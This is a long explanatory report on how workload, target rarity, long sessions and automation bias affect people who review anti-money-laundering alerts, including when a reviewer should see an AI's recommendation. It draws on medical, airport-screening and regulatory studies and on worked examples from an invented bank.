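A patent examiner who finds no reason to reject an application must grant it, so less searching means more approvals. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, later work by Frakes and Wasserman found that hurried examiners wrongly approved more patents but showed no similar rise in wrong rejections. The direction of this error matters for banks because closing an alert is also easier than writing a report, which takes hours.

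If an Alderwick reviewer had 15 minutes instead of half an hour, these studies suggest the following would be dropped first. The list is inferred from studies in laboratories and patent offices, and its exact order is a guess.

1. **Looking beyond the alert**, at linked accounts, the other party and older cases.
2. **Asking someone**, whether the customer, the branch or a colleague.
3. **Pursuing borderline cases.** A slightly odd payment starts to count as normal.
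4. **Writing specific reasons** for closing the alert.

The reviewer would still compare the payment with the customer's usual activity, which the screen has already done. In the furniture importer's case, the bank would probably not have learned that the paying company was five weeks old, and nobody would have asked for the invoice.

### How much accuracy falls

As the three smear technicians sped up, the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell by a fifth, from 10.4% at their usual pace to 8.3% in the last phase. Other technicians rechecked every slide and found that the proportion of abnormal cases the three had missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. That rise was based on 11 and 21 missed cases and could have been due to chance (P = .08).

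The true figures were probably higher, because rechecking also misses cases. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that it finds only about 30% of missed cases. Tripling the misses to allow for this would put the share missed at roughly 11% before and 21% after, though multiplying the counts adds no evidence that the rise was real. The three reviewers also differed a great deal. The fastest increased her speed the least, but her abnormal findings fell by 27%, compared with 6% and 13% for the other two.

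Elsheikh reports in a later article that a second study of three technicians, using a different machine, had similar results. In most of the missed cases, the machine had selected at least one field containing the abnormality, and the technician had looked at that field without recognising the abnormality.

Reviewers can take on more cases, up to a point, without making more mistakes. In a presentation to a US government advisory committee, Elsheikh (2012) reviewed studies of smear screening and reported that workload had no effect on accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103 slides, machine assistance consistently helped technicians find serious abnormalities. Above 100, detection could fall.

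The US limit for manual screening is 100 slides in eight hours, according to *Informatics applied to cytology*. Regulators allowed up to 200 with the machine, partly because a trial reported rates as high as 320 a day. The researchers calculated that figure by multiplying the highest hourly rate by eight, and nobody in the trial screened that many slides in a day. A bank makes the same mistake if it sets a daily target from its reviewers' best hour.

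Radiologists show a steeper decline over the day. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,191 bowel scans that seven radiologists read at two British hospitals. The radiologists found polyps or cancers, confirmed by later examination, in 12.3% of the scans they read first in the day but only 7.6% of those they read fifth or later. When they reported something, later examination confirmed it about 90% of the time, however many scans they had already read. If bank reviewers behaved the same way, a manager who checked only the reports they filed would see no decline in accuracy.

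Part of the fall in detection may have occurred because urgent scans were read first, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order. Haste does not seem to explain all of it. At one hospital the radiologists spent less time on later scans, but at the other their time on normal scans stayed the same and detection still fell. Tiredness or fading attention may have contributed. Laboratory evidence supports a separate effect of speed. Obaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who moved through the images faster saw less of the bowel wall and found fewer polyps.

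Other estimates are milder. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raised the risk of missing something by 25%. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) found no significant link at an Australian hospital between the number of X-rays an hour and the accuracy of radiographers' first comments on them (P = 0.136). However, accuracy was always below 85% in hours with more than seven examinations. The hospital also put three radiographers on its busiest shift and one on its quietest, and the extra staff may have prevented the overload that the researchers were looking for.

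In at least one case, reviewers worked faster with no apparent loss of accuracy. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy et al., 2025) compared a newer digital system for reading smears with the older machine. Review time fell from 138.0 to 70.1 seconds, and agreement with the final diagnosis stayed about the same. A tool that gathers a customer's records for a reviewer might save time just as safely, but the study doesn't show that reviewers could do the same work equally well under a shorter deadline.

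We found no study that measured accuracy against caseload in a financial crime team. *PixSim* had to assume that analysts recognise between 50% and 85% of fraud, depending on the type. The nearest evidence from finance concerns stock analysts, though forecasting earnings is very different from judging suspicious payments. Research cited in *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that their performance declined as they made successive forecasts on the same day.

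### How a better screen can find less crime

The bank's overall sensitivity is the screen's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewers'. Suppose Alderwick replaces its screen with one that catches more but produces far more alerts.

| Alderwick, 500 reportable cases a month (invented) | Screen catches | Reviewers catch, of those | Bank reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 80% (400) | 90% | 72% (360) |
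| New screen, overloaded reviewers | 90% (450) | 70% | 63% (315) |

The new screen finds 50 more real cases, but the bank reports 45 fewer. A test of the screen alone would show a clear improvement.

The break-even point is the reviewer sensitivity at which the new arrangement finds as much as the old one. Here it is 72% / 90% = 80%. The bank is better off with the new screen only if the reviewers' sensitivity stays above 80%.

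The result depends on whether reviewers would get that much worse, and the medical evidence is mixed. With the tripled misses, the smear technicians' sensitivity fell from about 89% to 79%, close to the break-even point, after they cut their time per slide by only a quarter. But if doubling the pace raised misses by just 25%, Alderwick's reviewers would miss 12.5% of cases instead of 10%, and the bank would report 79% of its real cases with the new screen. To find out how much its own reviewers would decline, a bank has to measure them before and after the change.

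The calculation also assumes that the extra cases are as easy to recognise as the old ones, which is unlikely, since the old screen missed them. That alone would not make the new screen harmful, because the loss comes from reviewers hurrying through everything else. If reviewers still caught 90% of the original 400 cases and only half of the additional 50, the bank would report 385, or 25 more than before.

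The same arithmetic can justify sending reviewers fewer alerts. If Alderwick raised the new screen's threshold until it caught 85%, and the extra time brought reviewers back up to 85%, the bank would again catch 72% overall. But it would need to know which cases the higher threshold was discarding.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank set its monitoring system to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). It capped alerts from the six of its 22 detection rules that produced the most. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this time. It still had only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and competitors were hiring them away because it paid below the market rate.

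Staff understood why the caps existed. One employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on was "based solely on staffing levels". In December 2009 the bank's AML officer warned the chief compliance officer that the team was "stretched dangerously thin" and projected that alerts would rise by 47%. The following April, the AML officer asked to discuss hiring. The chief compliance officer adjusted the monitoring to what the existing team could handle instead of adding staff.

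The bank had investigated samples of alerts from just below its limits since 2007. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had sampled over the past year led to a SAR, whereas 3.8% of the alerts above Alderwick's threshold are reportable. A rate of 50% means the bank's limits were too high. Some employees wanted to lower them, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

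Besides using the caps, the bank kept its queue short by blocking new alerts on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. In June 2013, wire-transfer monitoring produced alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

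U.S. Bank later reviewed transactions from several six-month periods, including some it had never monitored. The review produced more than 24,000 alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering over $700 million. At Alderwick's rate of half an hour per alert, 24,000 alerts would take 100 reviewer-months, or the work of about eight people for a year, not counting the time to write the reports. FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million, part of which the bank could satisfy through its parent company's settlement with the Justice Department.

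FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations during his tenure. The agency objected to more than the existence of a limit. It had already told the industry that it considered capping alerts based on staffing levels reckless, and U.S. Bank had kept its caps after its own tests showed the harm they did.

### CommunityBank of Texas

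U.S. Bank kept alerts away from its investigators. At CommunityBank of Texas, which has no connection with Community Federal, analysts reviewed about 100 alerts a day, according to FinCEN's order against the bank. One person working eight hours without a break would have had less than five minutes per alert. Even three people sharing the alerts would have had under 15 minutes for each, the same as Alderwick's reviewers after their alerts doubled.

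The OCC (2021) found that weak internal controls kept the bank from filing complete SARs on time for about $100 million of suspicious activity. It fined the bank $1 million, separate from the bank's settlement with FinCEN.

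## Keeping reviewers attentive when real cases are rare

Alderwick reviewers would still miss real cases even if they all had the full 30 minutes for each alert, because people tend to overlook things that are rare. Only one alert in 26 is real, so a reviewer who handles 12 a day sees a real case about once every two days.

Researchers study three separate effects that can lead reviewers to miss real cases. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection the longer someone keeps watch. *Alert fatigue* is a decline in the attention people give to alerts after many have proved unimportant.

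| Effect | What drives it | What a manager would see |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence effect | The share of cases that are real | More misses and fewer false reports, even early in the day |
| Vigilance decrement | Time since the last break | Good work early in a session and worse work later, until the reviewer rests |
| Alert fatigue | Past experience with a kind of alert | Quick closures of alerts from a noisy rule, but careful work on others |

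To look for a vigilance decrement, Alderwick could compare the same reviewers' accuracy early and late in a session. For alert fatigue, it could compare their accuracy on alerts from its noisiest rule and from a reliable one, reviewed in the same hour. For the prevalence effect, it could give some reviewers a queue with more real cases for a fortnight and see whether they missed a smaller share of them. Each comparison requires planting cases with known answers in the queue.

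The prevalence effect and alert fatigue are the hardest to separate because few of a noisy rule's alerts are real. Researchers also disagree about how to measure alert fatigue. One clue is whether the reviewer opened the documents. Someone with alert fatigue closes the file half-read, whereas the prevalence effect can also influence someone who reads everything and still wants more evidence.

### How a stricter standard produces misses

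Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they act. In a simple model, a reviewer finishes each file with a numerical level of suspicion, which averages 0 for innocent customers and 2 for real cases. The levels in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap, and some innocent customers look more suspicious than some launderers.

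The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime") and measures the reviewer's ability to tell real cases from innocent customers. Here it is 2. The reviewer reports every case above a cut-off called the *criterion*. With the criterion at 1, halfway between the averages, 16% of real cases fall below it (misses) and 16% of innocent customers land above it (false alarms). If the reviewer raises the criterion to 2, misses rise to 50% and false alarms drop to 2%.

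| Criterion, with d′ = 2 (Alderwick, invented) | Real cases missed, of 400 | Innocent customers reported, of 9,995 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 63 | 1,586 | 1,649 |
| 2 (stricter) | 200 | 227 | 427 |
| 2.6 (fewest mistakes) | 290 | 47 | 337 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. A reviewer who only tries to be right as often as possible will drift towards the bottom row and miss nearly three-quarters of the real cases. That would be sensible if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, but a missed case usually harms a bank more than an unnecessary report does.

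A bank that knows a reviewer's hit rate (another name for sensitivity) and false-alarm rate can work out both quantities:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations, and *c* is the criterion measured from the neutral point. The neutral reviewer has a hit rate of 84% (z = 1) and a false-alarm rate of 16% (z = −1), so d′ is 2 and *c* is 0. For the stricter reviewer, the *z* values are 0 and −2, so d′ is still 2 but *c* is 1. If misses and false alarms both rise, d′ has fallen, and the reviewer may be tired or may find the cases too difficult.

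The d′ formula assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) argues that this is wrong for X-rayed bags. Screeners' ordinary d′ scores improved implausibly when threats were rarer, so Buser used an adjusted measure. Laundering cases probably vary more than ordinary customers do, so a bank should treat d′ as a rough guide.

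### What happens when targets are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find targets in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (recounted in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Wolfe later proposed that when targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and want more evidence before they report one. A bank reviewer could do both, by reading less of the file and by explaining away what is in it.

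In the most convincing test with professionals, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. They also flagged 27% of the healthy women, compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

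*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one. The effect size was 1.8, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average effect is probably too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, but the direction was very consistent. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of images contained a target, a range that includes Alderwick's 3.8%.

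The shift seems to come from doing the task rather than from being told how rare the targets are. Buser told 71 professional airport screeners what share of bags would contain a threat, but their criterion moved only as they worked, and it settled after about 20 minutes. A reviewer who moves to a new queue might adjust just as quickly.

Some kinds of crime are much rarer in the queue than others. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from an airport-security smartphone game and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. If four of Alderwick's 400 real cases a month involved forged shipping papers, each of its 44 reviewers would see one about every 11 months.

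Unlike bank work, many of these experiments told people after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift with such feedback, probably because people kept learning that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes shift the other way and start counting doubtful items as targets when real ones become scarce. In a face-matching experiment, which resembles checking a customer against a passport photo, the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback.

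The prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, may be weaker in a bank, because reading a case file is closer to classifying than to spotting an object and reviewers are seldom told when they miss a case. Some reviewers may even become too suspicious. But radiologists in a clinic missed 30% of the cancers inserted among their cases, even though they weren't told about their misses either.

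### Long sessions, breaks and rotation

Research on long watches began with radar operators in the Second World War. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, date the first major laboratory studies to 1948, when Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two places instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. The cause is still unsettled, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*. Some researchers think that attention runs out, and others that people gradually direct more of it to their own thoughts. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes another argument, that much of the decline occurs because observers come to need stronger evidence before they report a signal.

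The jump of a clock hand in a vigilance test lasts only a moment, but a bank case stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. The closest field evidence comes from breast screening in England. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read mammograms from more than a million women at their own pace. The experts found as large a share of cancers late in a session as at the start, even after 200 women without a 20-minute break. Over the session, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the time they spent on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

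The experts seem to have become stricter without missing more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts began by recalling so many women with minimal signs of cancer that a stricter standard removed mostly false alarms. In a Norwegian study they cite, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancers found also fell by 5%. A bank reviewer who already reports very little has fewer false alarms to eliminate, so becoming stricter would probably mean missing more real cases. Self-paced work does not guarantee steady detection either, since the radiologists who read bowel scans found fewer polyps as the day went on.

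Screeners at European airports must stop after 20 minutes of X-ray images and either rest for ten minutes or rotate to another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, write that this limit probably came from vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening. They let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour, and detection fell over the session only when bags came quickly. They also cite an earlier airport study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of test threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, while detection stayed level at slower rates. Screeners in both groups rested or changed tasks when they stopped, so the experiment can't show whether rotation works as well as rest.

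Breaks may do more for reviewers' wellbeing than for their accuracy. In Buser's laboratory study of 71 screeners, some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work and others worked for an hour straight. Both groups detected about the same number of threats, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress. For Alderwick, this evidence favours letting reviewers choose when to take breaks and monitoring the pace of work. Fixed breaks every 20 minutes would interrupt the average case.

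### Alerts that people have learned to dismiss

Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that doctors ignore up to 90% of the pop-up warnings that hospital software shows them about drug conflicts or gaps in a patient's records. Some of those warnings should be ignored, such as a reminder to book breast cancer screening for a patient in a hospice. A high dismissal rate can therefore mean that doctors have alert fatigue and have stopped reading the warnings, that the warnings are useless, or both.

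The figure would not apply to a bank. A pop-up interrupts a doctor during other work, and the doctor can dismiss it quickly. A bank reviewer's whole job is to review alerts, and the reviewer should record a reason for closing each one.

Computer security analysts are more comparable because they also work through a queue and pass difficult alerts to senior colleagues. In their review, Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope with frequent false alerts. Analysts write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skim the queue by severity, and rely too heavily on the software's severity score. An attacker who produces low-severity alerts can then get past the analysts. A launderer who learned which alerts a bank closes fastest would have the same advantage. But the evidence that analysts' decisions get worse comes largely from their own impressions, and few of the reviewed studies took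 place in working security centres.

The natural remedy is to remove useless alerts. At Vanderbilt, Siru Liu and colleagues trained a model on two years of responses to nearly 3 million alerts to suggest when an alert should not appear. Of its 1,727 suggestions, 96 matched changes that staff later made by hand or practices that clinicians endorsed. Those 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts. Liu's team calculated this reduction from past data, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would have paid more attention to the remaining alerts. A bank that copied the method would also need people to check each suggestion, or it could repeat the mistake of Alderwick's retrained screen.

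### Better screens and rarer errors

A screen that removes false alerts also makes real cases less rare in the queue. If Alderwick could remove half its false alerts without losing any real ones, real cases would make up 7.4% of the queue instead of 3.8%.

The direct effect on reviewers' criterion might be modest. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence, which implies that Alderwick's improvement would undo only about a tenth of the average shift. Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship, in which each doubling of frequency helps by a similar amount, and that would put the gain nearer a quarter. Both estimates extrapolate far from image-search results. The extra time is a more dependable benefit, since reviewers would have nearly twice as long for each alert.

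A person who only checks the AI's decisions faces the opposite trend. In the earlier example, Alderwick's software auto-closed 5,000 alerts, 50 of them wrongly. Someone checking all those closures would see one error per 100 files, the same rate as the targets in Wolfe's 1% condition. If the checker also missed 30% of them, 15 errors would get through.

Now suppose a better model makes only five errors in 5,000 files, and the checker, who almost never sees one, misses 60% of them. Three errors get through, so the bank is much better off, but nearly all the improvement comes from the model. At ten minutes a file, the checker spends 833 hours to catch two errors. A bank that still assumed a 70% catch rate would overestimate how much protection the checker provides.

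### Feedback and extra real cases

If rarity makes people miss targets, adding more targets might help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection of rare targets. That remedy was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

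Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea again with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Some students had 50 extra trials in a burst, half of them with a T, while others had 50 scattered through the task, all with a T. Both methods helped the students find more of the ordinary targets, and this time false alarms did not rise. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the detection rate rose from 68% to 76%.

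When students looked for two different letters and the extra trials contained only one of them, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because the extra trials drew their eyes towards shapes like the ones they had just practised on. So if a bank planted only suspicious cash deposits, its reviewers might get no better at detecting trade fraud.

Buser reports that airport software already projects fictional threats onto about 1% to 4% of bag images, partly to keep screeners alert. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each mammogram. Test cases also take up more of reviewers' time when each one takes half an hour to review. To raise the share of real-looking cases from 3.8% to 10%, Alderwick would have to plant about 710 test cases a month, and reviewing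 them would occupy three people full-time.

Feedback can help or harm, depending on its timing. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), 595 students watched characters flash by for nine minutes and had to respond only to a zero. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 with each block of trials among students who received no feedback, but by only 0.03 among those who saw their accuracy after each block. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that such summaries make the prevalence effect worse, although that result rests on a single publication. A periodic score on cases with known answers therefore looks safer than telling reviewers after every closure that they were right.

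The score should count both misses and false alarms. Kunar and colleagues had untrained volunteers search mammograms, 4% of which showed cancer, and falsely told some of them that they were missing about twice as many cancers as most people. Those volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling cancerous mammograms from normal ones (d′). Giving another group false figures for both kinds of error raised false alarms without reducing misses. A bank manager who truthfully told reviewers only about their misses might get much the same result as the study did with the first group.

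Appeals to motivation had mixed results. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers searching for letters, but not those searching mammograms for cancer. Explaining the medical importance of the task did help with the mammograms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets, though rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

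Becker and colleagues also note that making people wait before they answered did not remove the prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. These failures cast some doubt on minimum reading times and on prompts that list unopened documents, though an unopened bank statement is a more obvious gap than an unviewed part of an image.

In the laboratory, the prevalence effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. The effect returned when another team then asked whether the chosen item really was the target. Alderwick could likewise ask a reviewer to pick the most suspicious file in a batch, but someone would still have to decide whether to report it.

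## Deciding when and how reviewers see the AI's judgement

A reviewer can see the AI's recommendation before forming a view, after recording a decision, only when it differs from that decision, or never. The timing matters because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Most of the evidence below comes from medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer. Researchers have rarely run experiments like these on bank reviewers.

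### Why a reviewer who always agrees scores 98%

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Alderwick's AI recommends closing or reporting each of 10,000 alerts and is right on 9,800 of them. Its 200 errors are recommendations to close 100 of the 400 real cases and to report 100 innocent customers. A reviewer who always agrees with the AI is right 98% of the time, but catches none of these errors and misses a quarter of the real cases.

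A reviewer who checks the AI's work can look worse. Suppose this reviewer rejects half of the wrong recommendations but also 2% of the right ones. That leaves 100 of the AI's errors and adds 196 new ones, so accuracy falls to 97%. Yet the reviewer finds 344 real cases instead of 300. In general,

final errors = 200 × (1 − *h*) + 9,800 × *k*,

where *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects and *k* the share of right ones. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. A reviewer who catches half of the errors must therefore overturn no more than about 1% of the right recommendations to match the AI's accuracy. A bank that scores its reviewers on overall accuracy, or on how often they agree with the AI, rewards them for not checking.

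### How automation bias works in a file review

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error from automation bias in its summary of the research. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem it did not flag.

Suppose the AI had summarised the furniture importer's alert as "large seasonal order, consistent with the customer's trade" and recommended closing it. The review could then go wrong in three steps.

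1. The summary fixes the question. The reviewer checks whether furniture sales are seasonal instead of asking who the new payer is.
2. Contrary facts go unread. The company register would show that the payer is five weeks old, but nothing in the summary gives the reviewer a reason to open it.
3. A fluent reason passes for an investigation. The reviewer pastes the summary into the case notes, where anyone who reopens the file will find a tidy explanation that nobody tested.

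An experiment on ordinary judgement supports the first step. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people recruited online saw a number, or anchor, either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. Their estimates moved on average about half the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and about two-thirds of the way when it came afterwards.

Language models make the third step easier. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's verdict and justify doing so in writing. The study concluded that a coherent rationale created misplaced confidence and was not evidence of better judgement. Drafts of suspicious activity reports carry a similar risk. Drafts from *Co-Investigator AI* are 70% complete on average and save investigators about 61% of their time, according to its developers. The investigator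 still has to work out what is missing, which is difficult when the draft already reads like a finished report.

### What mammogram readers looked at

The second step, in which reviewers leave contrary facts unread, is hard to observe in a bank. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) observed something like it in *Automation bias in action* by tracking the eyes of ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then six weeks later interpreted them again with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and flagged 14 women who had none.

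On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found five or six of them instead of about ten. The readers' eyes also fixed on fewer points, 0.44 a second with AI compared with 0.47 without it.

With false prompts, by contrast, the readers' median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, even though their eyes rested for slightly less time on each point (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). A possible reason appears in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which describes a healthy woman whose mammogram received three prompts with scores of only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they worked alone, but only two did with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. If so, the same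 influence that helped readers clear healthy women did harm when the AI overlooked a cancer.

The AI was wrong on nearly half of the test cases, far more often than a usable product would be, and every reader worked without AI first. The differences in eye movement are also small, so the study is better evidence that readers missed more cancers than of why they did. But the readers had little experience with AI, and a bank reviewer who has seen a system get cases right for months might trust it more.

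*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older simulation that found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists made-up suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

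Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to make decisions in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all studied experts doing work like their own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI-assisted pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to a patient's detriment in only 0.2% of observations. Bank reviewers are also experts with a stake in the result, though they may have a target to meet too.

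Experiments on lending are closer to banking in subject, but their methods are less like real banking work. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged loan applications using 11 facts, all shown on screen. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged eight applications for practice and another eight in the main session. Participants had no documents to open, so they could not skip any, and 16 decisions give people little time to grow complacent.

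### Four arrangements compared

In each of the following arrangements, the AI has already gathered the evidence.

1. Recommendation first: the reviewer reads the AI's recommendation and reasons, checks them against the file, and accepts or rejects them.
2. Own decision first: the reviewer reads the file and records a decision with a reason, then sees the AI's recommendation and may change the decision. The software keeps both versions.
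3. Disagreement only: the reviewer records a decision, and software compares it with the AI's. If they match, the case moves on. If they differ, someone looks at both.
4. Evidence only: the AI offers no score, recommendation or draft reason, and the reviewer decides from the documents.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing doctors the AI's opinion before they answered with showing it afterwards. In the study, 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. It was also slightly quicker, taking 631 seconds a case against 688, and the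 gap widened when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

These results favour showing the recommendation first, but the AI was better at the task than the doctors. Alone, it scored 87% to 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, so the doctors generally gained by following it. Its advice also contained no planted errors. A bank that keeps reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know how they behave when it is wrong.

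To estimate the extra review time at Alderwick, we assume that an alert takes 20 minutes to decide once the AI has gathered the evidence. Seeing the recommendation afterwards adds two minutes, in line with the 9% difference in the doctors' trial. The time added by the disagreement-only arrangement depends on how often the reviewer and the AI differ. If reviewers working alone would be wrong on 500 of the 10,000 alerts, including 60 of the 200 that the AI gets wrong, they would disagree with it on 580. The AI would be right on 440 of these and the reviewer on 140. We assume that each disagreement takes ten more minutes to settle.

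| Arrangement (Alderwick, invented) | Hours for 10,000 alerts | Reviewers needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | 3,333 | 28 | The reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation |
| Own decision first | 3,667 | 31 | The reviewer gives up a right decision |
| Disagreement only | 3,430 | 29 | The reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, so nobody looks again |
| Evidence only | 3,333 | 28 | The AI leaves out a fact, or nothing corrects the reviewer's own mistake |

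The first arrangement would probably take reviewers less time as they learned that the AI is usually right. A manager might count that as a saving when reviewers were only reading less.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's judgement are only partly protected from its errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before they saw a language model's answer. In 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a milder result for 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent,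 but it appeared to make the resulting mistakes worse.

The AI also needs to reach its judgement independently of the reviewer. In the doctors' trial, participants pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested it had not. If Alderwick wants a second opinion, its software should record the AI's recommendation before the AI receives anything the reviewer has written.

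If reviewers see the AI's judgement only when it disagrees with theirs, the 60 shared mistakes get no second look. Reviewers would also learn that silence means the AI agrees, and might take it as confirmation. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that real systems withhold advice for many reasons, including uncertainty and task difficulty. Alderwick should therefore show a different message when the AI has made no judgement.

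Showing reviewers the AI's evidence without its recommendation still affects where they look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. In a bank, focusing reviewers' attention this way would be efficient only if the AI selected the right documents.

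For most alerts at Alderwick, the disagreement-only arrangement seems best. It keeps the reviewer's first decision independent and adds less than a third of the time that the own-decision-first arrangement adds. A second reviewer should settle the disagreements, because the first has just seen the AI confidently disagree and may defer to it. The case for showing the AI's recommendation first would be stronger if the AI proved much more accurate than the reviewers in tests, and if they rarely caught its errors even when working alone.

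### Explanations

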